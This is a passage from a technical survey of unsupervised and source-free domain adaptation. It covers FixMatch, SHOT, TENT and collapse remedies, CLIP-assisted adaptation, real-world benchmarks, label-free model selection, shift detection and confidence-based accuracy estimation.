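Consistency training teaches a model to give the same prediction for altered copies of an input. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined it with pseudo-labels. Their method makes two copies of each unlabelled image u. The weak copy α(u) is at most flipped and shifted slightly, while the strong copy A(u) is heavily distorted and has a patch blanked out. If the model gives some class a probability of at least 0.95 on the weak copy, that class ŷ becomes the pseudo-label for the strong copy. For n unlabelled images, the loss is

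$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\max_k p_k(\alpha(u_i)) \ge 0.95\big]\,\big(-\log p_{\hat y_i}(A(u_i))\big),$$

which FixMatch adds to the ordinary loss on labelled images. With only 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch had an error of 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for pseudo-labels alone. But the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same benchmark, so this experiment tested learning from few labels, not adaptation to a new domain.

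The loss enforces agreement near each input, not correctness in a new domain. If the model is confidently wrong about both copies in the same way, there is almost no loss to reduce. A shortcut that survives the distortions also survives the training. In the pneumonia study, for example, most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so blanking out one patch wouldn't hide it. (The next section covers how self-training does on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts.)

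### Adapting without the source data

Hospitals often can't share patient data but can share a trained model. Source-free adaptation uses only that model and unlabelled target inputs. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) presents the standard method, SHOT, which is designed for neural networks. SHOT splits the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. It freezes the classifier, which contains the source's class boundaries, and retrains the extractor so that each target input's features fall clearly within one class.

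The loss has three terms. Let p(x) be the predicted class probabilities for input x, p̄ their average over the target data, and H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k the entropy. Then

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(x))\big] \;-\; H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p_{\hat y}(x)\big].$$

The first term rewards confident predictions. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and 0 for 100% and 0%. The second term rewards spreading predictions across all the classes. Without it, the model could reduce the entropy to zero by assigning every input to the same class with certainty.

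The third term trains on pseudo-labels ŷ that SHOT derives from clusters in the target data. SHOT computes an average feature vector for each class, weighting each input by its predicted probability for that class, and labels every input with the class of the nearest average. It then recomputes the averages from these labels and relabels the inputs. This can correct the label of an input that the classifier puts on the wrong side of a boundary but whose features resemble those of its true class.

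Liang and colleagues tested combinations of these terms on two benchmarks. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, including clip art and photographs, which gives 12 source–target pairs. In VisDA-C, the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs.

| Training on target inputs | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| None (source-only model) | 60.2% | 46.6% |
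| Entropy | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and diversity | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Entropy, diversity and ordinary pseudo-labels | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| Entropy, diversity and cluster pseudo-labels (SHOT) | 71.8% | 82.9% |

On Office-Home, rewarding only confidence made the model worse than no adaptation, and the diversity term produced most of the improvement. SHOT also beat the 67.6% scored by the best earlier method with access to source data. That comparison favors SHOT, because its source-only model already scored 60.2%, compared with 46.1% for the usual baseline.

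Adaptation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on particular classes. On VisDA-C, accuracy on cars fell from 67.6% to 57.3% after adaptation, even though the average over classes rose by 36 points.

The diversity term also assumes that the classes are about equally common in the target. Suppose 5% of target cases are positive. If the model labels every case correctly and with certainty, the first two terms add up to −0.20. If it labels half the cases positive with equal certainty, they add up to −0.69, so the loss favours many false positives. The pseudo-label term may counteract this, but it depends on the same model's predictions.

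### Adapting while the classifier is in use

SHOT needs a collection of target inputs and several passes through it. Test-time adaptation instead updates a classifier as inputs arrive. Its best-known method is TENT, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, which changes only the network's normalisation layers. These layers rescale each feature z in two steps:

$$\bar z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad z' = \gamma \bar z + \beta.$$

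An ordinary network normalizes features with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from its source training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the source, but fog lowers these to 6 and 1. A foggy image with a value of 7 is above average for its domain, but normalizing with the source statistics gives −1.5 instead of the +1 that the target statistics would give.

For each batch of target inputs, TENT does the following:

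1. It replaces μ and σ with the values for the current batch.
2. It predicts a class for each input.
3. It computes the average entropy of those predictions and changes the scales γ and shifts β to reduce it. The new values apply from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the adapted model was never better than the unadapted one. They justify the entropy loss by showing that, on images with artificial damage such as noise or blur, confident predictions are more often right.

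On the most severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics alone and 14.3% with TENT. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Recomputing the statistics gave more than 80% of TENT's improvement on both datasets, without any training on predictions. Recomputed statistics can correct the mean and spread of each feature but not the relationships between features. Rescaling each feature separately leaves their correlations unchanged, although Karatsiolis and Kamilaris (2025) argue in *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* that normalisation also removes correlations.

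TENT is less useful for other shifts. It did not help on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, probably because those images are harder but lack the altered contrast or noise that new statistics can correct. For a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, it reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass. In the opposite direction, a much harder shift, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. At that starting error, most of the predictions that TENT was making more confident were wrong.

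### Why models collapse to one class

TENT's entropy loss is zero if the model gives every input the same class with certainty. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem for a single input and avoided it by optimising shared parameters over a batch of inputs. This makes collapse less likely, but the model can still assign a whole batch to one class with zero loss.

A simplified model shows how collapse can start. Suppose TENT can change only one number, b, which it adds to every image's log-odds of being a dog. A batch contains eight dogs and two cats, and the classifier is right about all ten with 73% confidence, so the log-odds are +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Raising b makes the classifier more certain about the dogs and, at first, less certain about the cats. Because there are more dogs, the average entropy still falls:

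| b | Confidence that a dog is a dog | Confidence that a cat is a dog | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 0.27 |

At b = 2 the classifier labels both cats as dogs, and from then on every image in the batch pushes b higher.

With five dogs and five cats, the pushes cancel at b = 0. This balance is stable only if the classifier's confidence is above about 82%, where the second derivative of the average entropy at b = 0 becomes positive. Adaptation then corrects a small drift towards either class, but at lower confidence it makes the drift grow. This agrees with *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that collapse in real networks was most common under severe shifts.

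Niu and colleagues identify several conditions that make test-time adaptation unstable. They often occur together in practice:

- **Small batches.** The mean of n independent values has a standard error of σ/√n. For a feature with one value per image, that is an eighth of a standard deviation with 64 images and half of one with four.
- **Skewed class order.** If a camera sees only dogs for several minutes, normalisation subtracts what the dogs have in common, which removes part of the evidence that they are dogs. The entropy loss meanwhile pushes the model towards whichever class dominates its predictions.
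- **Mixed shifts.** If a batch contains both foggy and dark images, one mean and one standard deviation won't suit either kind.

These problems get worse over long streams because each update starts from the previous one. A slightly biased model makes slightly biased predictions, and the next update uses them. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) point out in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that the usual benchmarks are too short to test stability over long streams.

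### Preventing collapse

One remedy is to use a network whose normalisation layers compute their statistics within each input, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect them. Niu and colleagues found that such networks adapt more stably but can still collapse. During collapse, the gradients often became very large and then shrank rapidly, which suggests that a few unreliable inputs were causing damaging updates.

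Other methods therefore choose which inputs to learn from. EATA, for example, skips inputs with high entropy, which can hurt performance according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), and inputs too similar to earlier ones. SAR, an earlier method by Niu's team, also skips high-entropy inputs. For the rest, it looks for parameters θ where the entropy E stays low even after a small change ε:

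$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} E(x;\, \theta+\epsilon).$$

A single bad update then does less harm. The newer version adds penalties on the features, because Niu and colleagues found that features became strongly correlated as a model collapsed. In one test with skewed class order, these penalties raised accuracy by 21.9% over SAR.

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, use masked images instead. A model should become less certain as more of an image is hidden, so they train it to keep the entropies of its predictions in that order while bringing its predictions for the different versions closer together. The ordering is meant to prevent collapse, since a collapsed model would be equally certain about every version.

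The simplest remedy is to restore the original weights at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps, as *RDumb* (2023) does. This limits how long errors can build up, but *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule may discard useful adaptation or reset the model only after it has collapsed. SAR, described in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), instead resets when its average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

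Lim and colleagues instead monitor how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes. They average the model's raw class scores over a batch, convert the result into probabilities p̂ and compute

$$C = \sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k.$$

This is close to SHOT's diversity term, but used as a warning sign instead of a training target. C needs no labels, yet its correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88 on a long stream of difficult images. When C rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It resets more layers the further C has risen. On the hardest version of a benchmark with gradually changing image corruption, the full method improved on the best earlier result by 44%.

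But a high C doesn't always mean collapse. If the camera records only dogs, a correct model will also concentrate its predictions on one class. The alarm can't distinguish the two cases without outside knowledge of what the camera records.

### A second opinion from a vision-language model

Filters and resets can limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels, but they add no new information about the target classes. In *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress that pseudo-labels become less reliable as the shift grows, which is when a developer most needs them. They trust only low-entropy predictions. For every other target image, they choose a class and use an image generator to turn the image into an example of that class, keeping the target's style. The new image's label is then known, provided the generator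 follows the instruction. Their largest reported gain over earlier methods on Office-Home was 18.6 points, for adaptation from photographs to clip art.

Most recent work also uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which can classify target images from the class names alone. *COSMO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines this model's predictions with those of the source model. For each image, it takes a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities and converts the result back into probabilities. Each model's weight is proportional to log K − H(p), where K is the number of classes and H(p) is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, so the more confident model gets more weight.

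Suppose the only classes are cat and dog. The source model gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat, while CLIP gives it a 60% probability of being a dog. The source model gets 95% of the weight, and the combined prediction is 89% cat. COSMO trains a copy of the source model on these combined predictions and also adjusts the vectors that represent the wording of CLIP's prompt. It recomputes the combined predictions as both models change, but limits how far the more certain ones move from their initial values. After training, the developer keeps only the adapted copy of the source model.

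Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, use two helpers in a method called CoMA. The second is InstructBLIP, a model that can answer questions about images. When both helpers choose the same class, that class becomes the pseudo-label. DomainNet-126 has 126 classes in four styles, including sketches and paintings. Average accuracy over all source–target pairs was:

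| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| SHOT | 71.9% | 68.1% |
| CLIP alone, no adaptation | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| COSMO with CLIP | 86.4% | 85.1% |
| CoMA with CLIP and InstructBLIP | 90.7% | 87.6% |

CLIP alone beats SHOT by 7 points on Office-Home and 12 on DomainNet-126, without using the source model or adapting to the target images. A developer who replaced the source model with CLIP would get 20 of COSMO's 27 points of improvement on Office-Home, and about 25 of its 30 on DomainNet-126. Comparing COSMO with its helper, CLIP, isolates the benefit of adaptation, which is 7.3 points on Office-Home and 4.9 on DomainNet-126. CoMA's advantage on Office-Home also shrinks when it is compared with InstructBLIP, which scores 85.2% alone. With both CLIP and InstructBLIP as helpers, COSMO reaches 92.0%.

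The source model contributes some useful information. On Office-Home, combining its predictions with CLIP's raises accuracy from 79.1% to 81.6% before any training. On VisDA-C, where the source-only model is much weaker than CLIP, the same combination lowers accuracy from 87.3% to 84.5%, although training then raises it to 91.4%.

The method for resolving disagreements between the two models also matters. Li and colleagues looked at Office-Home images that only one of the models had initially classified correctly. Training the target model directly on CLIP's predictions preserved 42.8% of the answers that only the source model had right and adopted 95.2% of those that only CLIP had right. COSMO preserved far more of the source model's correct answers (78.1%) while adopting slightly fewer of CLIP's (91.1%).

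This assumes that the more confident model is right, which is often true. Among the images that only one model had right, the difference in entropy identified the right model with an AUROC of 0.83. Li and colleagues don't treat entropy as a calibrated probability of being correct. If both models are confidently wrong about an image, combining them strengthens the error, as in ordinary self-training. The helper may also be less accurate in a specialised domain than on these benchmarks, whose styles are common in web training data.

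## Whether adaptation helps, and how to choose a method without target labels

Almost every adaptation method comes with experiments in which it beats the source-only model. These experiments are weak evidence that the method will help on a new problem, because many of them test the same few kinds of shift, such as photographs to drawings, and the researchers usually used target labels to choose which model to report.

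### Tests on real-world shifts

WILDS is a benchmark whose domains are real hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries and groups of users. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets and called the result WILDS 2.0. They compared source-only training with three families of methods:

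- DANN and CORAL match features across domains.
- Pseudo-labelling, FixMatch and Noisy Student train on the model's own predictions. Noisy Student finishes training one model before using its pseudo-labels to train the next.
- Self-supervised pretraining starts with a task that needs no labels. SwAV, for example, learns to put altered copies of an image in the same cluster.

The only clear gains were on two image classification datasets. Camelyon17 has tissue patches from a new hospital, and FMoW has satellite images from later years. On a third dataset, which asks for the biological activity of molecules, every method did worse than no adaptation:

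| Method | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | FMoW (accuracy in the worst region) | Molecules (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 82.0% | 34.8% | 28.3% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 26.6% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 20.4% |
| Pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 33.7% | 19.7% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | not tested |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 27.5% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | not tested |

Faulty code probably doesn't explain the failures, since the same implementations, except CORAL, beat source-only training on a standard shift from photographs to sketches. The unlabelled FMoW images could be useful for training, because a model trained with their true labels reached 58.7%.

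Much of the progress on Camelyon17 needed no target data. Randomly altering the training images, including their colours, raised the source-only model from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because hospitals' stains differ in colour. SwAV added another 9.4 points. The successful methods also rely on such alterations, and nobody has equally good alterations for text or molecules.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of data, with 51 source–target pairs of images, texts, tables and brain signals. It concentrated on 20 "shallow" methods, which adjust fixed features instead of training a neural network, and chose each method's settings without target labels. The best method on average was one of the simplest, a linear transformation of the source features that matches their mean and covariance to the target's. Averaged over eight datasets, it raised accuracy from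 65% to 71%, but more than half of that gain came from one collection of newsgroup posts. On four of the eight datasets, accuracy changed by one percentage point or less.

On simulated data, the effect of adaptation depended heavily on the type of shift. Optimal transport moves the source data onto the target data with the least total movement. It raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when the appearance of the classes had changed, but lowered it from 85% to 57% under label shift. Accuracy falls under label shift because when one class is rarer in the target, some of its source examples have to land among the target examples of another class. Reweighting was much safer under label shift, but on the real datasets most reweighting methods performed about the same as the source-only model.

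Neural methods did better on images and worse on brain signals, where there was little data. On Office-Home, minimum class confusion (MCC), which trains the model not to split its probability between classes, raised accuracy from 58% to 66%. DANN reached 59% on Office-Home and lowered accuracy on brain signals from 54% to 41%.

### How target labels inflate reported gains

Suppose a researcher trains an adaptation method with 100 different settings, and the resulting target accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 100 will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 77.5%. If the source-only model scores 72%, the published gain is 5.5 points. A developer who has no target labels and picks a setting at random should expect a loss of 2 points.

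One of the 100 settings does produce a model that scores 77.5%, but identifying it requires target labels. The published figure also depends on how many settings are tried. The best of ten would typically score 74.6%, so a new method can beat an equally good old one because it was tuned more heavily.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Of these, 35 had official code, and in 33 cases the code used target labels to choose models. Six papers reported using a particular label-free method, but the code for five of them used target labels.

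They then retrained the algorithms from 20 papers, tuning each equally and still using target labels to choose models. On the Office-Home pair of domains where the lead was largest, the best methods in papers from 2021 beat the source-only model by an average of 32.5 points. In the new tests, the largest lead was 12.7 points. The largest lead over DANN shrank from 20.3 points to 7.9. Smaller training sets and separate test images explain some of the change, but the older baselines were clearly stronger than the literature suggested.

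Some researchers still use target accuracy to choose which results to report. Huang and colleagues point out that this was true of all the competing methods in their tests on the wildlife-camera dataset TerraIncognita. They chose their own model without target labels, and it still scored 12.4% higher on average, so selecting without target labels doesn't rule out large gains.

### Scores that need no target labels

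A developer has to choose an algorithm, its settings and a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). A validator is a score used to make these choices without target labels.

**Source risk** is the error on held-out source data. It can't detect a shortcut, and it tends to favour models that have barely adapted, because adaptation often reduces source accuracy slightly.

**Importance-weighted validation** scores each method by its reweighted error on source data. As with reweighting generally, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the score, and concept shift makes it wrong.

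**Deep embedded validation** (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, makes two changes to importance weighting. It computes the weights from the network's features, where adapted domains overlap more than in the raw inputs. It also corrects for an unlucky sample, using the fact that the weights should average 1. Let W be the weights and L the weighted losses. Then

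$$\text{DEV} = \bar L - \frac{\text{Cov}(L,W)}{\text{Var}(W)}\,(\bar W - 1).$$

The earlier classifier is wrong on 5% of group A, which has a weight of 0.56, and 30% of group B, which has a weight of 5. Its target error is 17.5%. If the validation sample contains 13% from group B instead of 10%, the weighted error is 21.9%. The weights then average 1.13 instead of 1, and the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.33. DEV subtracts 0.33 × 0.13, or 4.4 points, and recovers 17.5%.

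DEV assumes that inputs with the same features have the same label probabilities in both domains. The earlier example with shifted intervals violates this assumption, and a classifier that is wrong on every target input has a weighted error of zero there. DEV also divides by a number near zero when the weights hardly vary, so its scores can become arbitrarily large. A later version, DEV-N, rescales the weights to prevent this.

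**Entropy** measures how uncertain the model's predictions are on target inputs. Lower is better, but a model that has collapsed to predicting one class also gets a perfect score.

**InfoMax** guards against this collapse. It is the first two terms of SHOT's loss with the sign reversed, so, like SHOT, it favours models that predict all classes equally often. It also can't detect a model that confidently swaps two classes.

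**Soft neighbourhood density** (SND) checks whether the target features form tight clusters. For feature vectors z scaled to length 1, it computes

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac1N\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where τ is a small constant. A high value means that each input has many close neighbours. Suppose a perfect model arranges 1,000 target inputs into ten tight, well-separated clusters of 100. Each input has 99 equally close neighbours, so SND is log 99 = 4.6. If a collapsed model puts all 1,000 inputs in the same place, SND is log 999 = 6.9, the highest possible score.

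**Reverse validation** adapts a model from the source to the target and uses it to label the target inputs. It then adapts a second model from those labeled inputs back to the source, and the score is this model's accuracy on the true source labels. This takes twice the training, and the score can be perfect even when both adaptations are wrong, for example if the first swaps cats and dogs and the second swaps them back.

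These failures are common in practice. In 2021, Musgrave and colleagues tested how well validators chose among all their models on 11 source–target pairs. On every pair, DEV and SND chose models no better than random guessing. Discarding models with less than 98% of the source-only model's source accuracy helped DEV. Its choices then averaged 67.5% target accuracy and InfoMax's averaged 68.7%, compared with 82.4% for the best available models. The filter didn't help SND, which suggests that some networks had collapsed on the target while still classifying the source well. On most pairs, choosing badly lost more accuracy than the best method gained over DANN.

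### How well validators choose

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compares validators on a million checkpoints from ten algorithms. One of the new validators, ClassAMI, clusters the features and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted classes. The paper identifies the validator that best ranked each algorithm's checkpoints on three image benchmarks, which was source accuracy for DANN and ClassAMI for MCC.

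The results below are averages over the five highest-scoring training runs. DomainNet-126, one of the three benchmarks, has 12 source–target pairs. The digit task, which was not used in the matching, goes from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds.

| Model | DomainNet-126, chosen with target labels | DomainNet-126, chosen by validator | Digits, chosen with target labels | Digits, chosen by validator |
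|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 50.3% | 50.3% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| DANN | 57.2% | 50.3% | 92.2% | 57.6% |
| MCC | 61.6% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 49.9% |

On DomainNet-126, MCC kept nearly all of its gain when ClassAMI, which needs no target labels, was used to choose the checkpoint. DANN lost all of its gain when source accuracy was used, because the unadapted model had the highest source accuracy. But target labels from the same benchmarks were needed to discover that ClassAMI works well with MCC. On the digit task, MCC with ClassAMI did worse than no adaptation, and a DANN model with 92% accuracy was not selected.

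Other comparisons don't agree on a best validator. Across all the methods and datasets that Lalou and colleagues tested, target accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with reverse validation, 0.56 with importance weighting, and 0.06 or less with DEV, entropy and SND. Pooling datasets may inflate the correlation for a validator that mainly separates easy datasets from hard ones, and even a reverse-validation score near 1 could correspond to any accuracy from 50% to 100%. Their benchmark also used target labels to choose each method's validator, reporting results from the one that gave the highest average target accuracy.

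*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation on medical images, which are a harder case. The study trained more than 80,000 models, using ten algorithms and 13 validators on 11 transfers between sets of brain scans, chest X-rays or retinal images. Training nearly always produced a good adapted model, and the best averaged only 3 points below a model trained on labelled target data. But choosing models with the validator that proved best for each transfer still gave results 6.4 points worse, on average, than the best available model.

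Whether adaptation helps can depend on the validator. One transfer involved detecting Alzheimer's disease in scans from two phases of a long-running study. Choosing with DEV-N among source-only checkpoints gave 80.9% accuracy, and choosing among the checkpoints of all the algorithms gave 85.7%, a gain of almost 5 points from adaptation. With InfoMax, the same change lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 83.2%.

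### Choosing by agreement

The same team proposes combining the validators. The method in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) has two levels, nomination within each algorithm and agreement across algorithms:

1. Each of the 13 validators nominates one checkpoint from each algorithm. With nine algorithms, this gives 117 nominations, some of them for the same checkpoint.
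2. For each target image, the method averages the class probabilities of the nominated models. The class with the highest average becomes the image's reference label.
3. Every checkpoint, nominated or not, gets a score for its agreement with the reference labels:

$$s(\theta) = \frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{images that both } \theta \text{ and the reference put in class } c}{\text{images that the reference puts in class } c}.$$

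4. The developer deploys the checkpoint with the highest score and can delete the rest.

Averaging over classes keeps a common class from dominating the score. Nominating within each algorithm matters because a validator may otherwise favour algorithms whose training objective is close to its own formula. For example, an algorithm that minimises entropy will do well on the entropy score whether or not its predictions are right.

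Xiong and colleagues tested the method on five transfers between sets of brain scans and two between sets of chest X-rays. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

| How the model was chosen | Average over seven transfers |
|---|---|
| DEV-N, the best single validator | 81.5% |
| Agreement with the average of all checkpoints | 83.0% |
| Two-level agreement | 84.5% |
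| Target labels | 90.8% |

The two-level method beat all the individual validators on five of the seven transfers. It keeps half of its 3-point advantage over DEV-N when it uses no validators and takes the average prediction of all checkpoints as the reference.

The 90.8% is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from picking the best of about 1,350 checkpoints on the same images used to measure its accuracy. Some of the brain-scan test sets have only about 80 people, so luck affects the result. Luck can't explain the whole gap, though, because on one of the chest X-ray transfers, where the test sets are much larger, two-level agreement reached 82.1% and the best checkpoint reached 89.7%.

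Selecting by agreement also favors models close to the consensus, even over more accurate ones. If the reference labels are 85% accurate, a perfect classifier agrees with about 85% of them, while a classifier that reproduces the reference labels, mistakes included, agrees with all of them. If most of the nominated models rely on the same shortcut, the chosen model will too.

### When adaptation does harm

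Adaptation can make a classifier worse than the source-only model, an effect called negative transfer. One cause is bias in the source model's predictions on the target data. In *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images*, Guichemerre, Karimian and colleagues (2026) applied a model trained on a small set of tissue images to images from a different organ, and it labelled most of them as cancer. Standard source-free methods trained on those labels, which strengthened the bias and often pushed the model towards predicting a single class.

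Their remedy finds classes that the model predicts more often than average, then lowers the probability of its least certain predictions for those classes. On six target domains, it beat the strongest earlier method at locating tumours by an average of more than 10 points. The rule could introduce errors if one class really is more common, although it leaves confident predictions unchanged.

Adaptation may also be harmful when the model has already learned the target domain. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the outputs of fixed language models to classify text as positive or negative. The source data were product and restaurant reviews. With film reviews as the target, no combination of DANN, MMD and a contrastive loss made any real difference. For each language model, all scores were within 0.006 of one another.

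Financial news was a more distant target. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative sentences. The general models have 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and FinBERT is a smaller model with extra training on financial text.

| Training | General, 0.6 billion | General, 4 billion | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
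| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.978 |

Adaptation doubled the small model's score, but the starting score was very low; a classifier that labels every sentence positive would score 0.38. DANN lowered FinBERT's score by more than 10 points. Tran and colleagues suggest that DANN erased features specific to financial text that FinBERT had already learned. MMD also matches the domains' features but didn't hurt FinBERT, which complicates this explanation. FinBERT scored highest with the contrastive loss, which pulls together source examples of the same class and doesn't compare the domains.

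The financial test set has only 93 examples. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, and DANN made FinBERT misclassify roughly ten more sentences in a single training run. The same 93 sentences served as the unlabelled target data. The setup is also unstable. With all three losses, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.944 when training adapted it to film reviews first, but averaged 0.428 over three runs when training adapted it directly to financial news.

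## Checking a new domain without labels

A developer who has only unlabelled data from a new domain may want to know whether the inputs have changed, how accurate the classifier is there, and whether to use it. These questions need different methods because accuracy can fall sharply even when the inputs look the same, and some changes in the inputs don't affect it.

### Have the inputs changed?

A two-sample test measures the difference between a source sample and a target sample, then computes how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if both came from one distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on images. Tests on raw pixels tend to lose power because there are so many dimensions, so most of the versions they tried first reduce each image to a few numbers. The main tests are:

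- The kernel test computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two samples. It then shuffles the inputs between the samples many times and counts how often the shuffled value is as large.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature at a time. It finds the cut-off at which the share of source values below it differs most from the share of target values below it.
- The chi-squared test compares how often the classifier predicts each class in the two samples.
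- The binomial test trains a domain discriminator on half of the data and checks whether its accuracy on the other half differs from 50%.

The best approach overall was to test the label classifier's outputs, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class probability. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the developer divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten classes and a 5% level, at least one test must have a p-value of 0.5% or lower to signal a shift. Lipton and colleagues had already shown that, under label shift, testing the outputs is enough to detect the shift if the confusion matrix has an inverse. Rabanser and colleagues found that it also worked well for other changes, such as added noise.

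A detected change may be too small to matter. Suppose a discriminator is right on 51% of 100,000 held-out inputs. A result this far from 50% would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. But if no discriminator can do better, the probability of any set of inputs differs by at most two percentage points between the domains. Under covariate shift, the classifier's error can then change by at most two points.

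A large change can also be harmless. In the earlier two-feature example, the features disagree more often in the target, and the classifier is less confident when they disagree. A test on the class probabilities would detect this change with a few hundred inputs. But the test would give the same result whether feature B had become unreliable, which lowers accuracy from 95% to 30%, or feature A had become unreliable, which leaves accuracy at 95%.

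A chi-squared test on the predicted classes would miss this change, because the classifier predicts each class half the time in both domains. Any reduction that maps many inputs to the same output can hide a shift like this. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect such cases to be very rare unless somebody constructs them. A more serious limitation is that no test on the inputs can detect concept shift that leaves their distribution unchanged.

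To judge whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the target inputs that the discriminator most confidently assigns to the target and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them. This requires some labels, and because the chosen inputs are the least typical of the source, accuracy on them may be lower than on the target as a whole.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

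The obvious label-free estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, but this is correct only if average confidence still matches accuracy in the target domain. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence differently:

1. Compute a confidence score for every held-out source input. This can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy of the probabilities.
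2. Choose the threshold so that the share of source scores above it equals the source accuracy.
3. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target scores above the same threshold.

If source accuracy is 92%, the developer picks the threshold that 92% of source scores exceed. If 78% of target scores exceed that threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 78%.

ATC requires only that the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equal the number of right ones below it, so the predictions above the threshold don't all have to be right. Garg and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, these two numbers stay equal under one kind of shift.

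Suppose a genuine feature has a size spread evenly between 1 and 11, and its sign gives the class. A shortcut feature has a size of 5, and its sign also points to one of the classes. The classifier adds the two features and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Its confidence is the total's distance from zero. For 90% of source inputs, the shortcut points to the correct class, and the classifier is always right. For the other 10%, the shortcut points to the wrong class, and the classifier is wrong whenever the genuine feature's size is below 5. This happens for 40% of these inputs, so the source error is 4%.

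A threshold of 2 puts exactly 4% of source inputs below it, all of them misled inputs with sizes from 3 to 7. Half of these are errors. The correct predictions below the threshold, with sizes from 5 to 7, are equal in number to the errors above it, with sizes from 1 to 3, so the two cancel out in the estimate. If the shortcut misleads on half of the target inputs instead of a tenth, the true error and the estimate both rise to 20%.

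The balance fails if the genuine feature changes. Suppose its size runs only from 1 to 6 in the target, and the shortcut again misleads on half of the inputs. The classifier is then wrong on 80% of the misled inputs, but only 60% of the misled inputs fall below the threshold. The estimated accuracy is therefore 70%, while the true accuracy is 60%.

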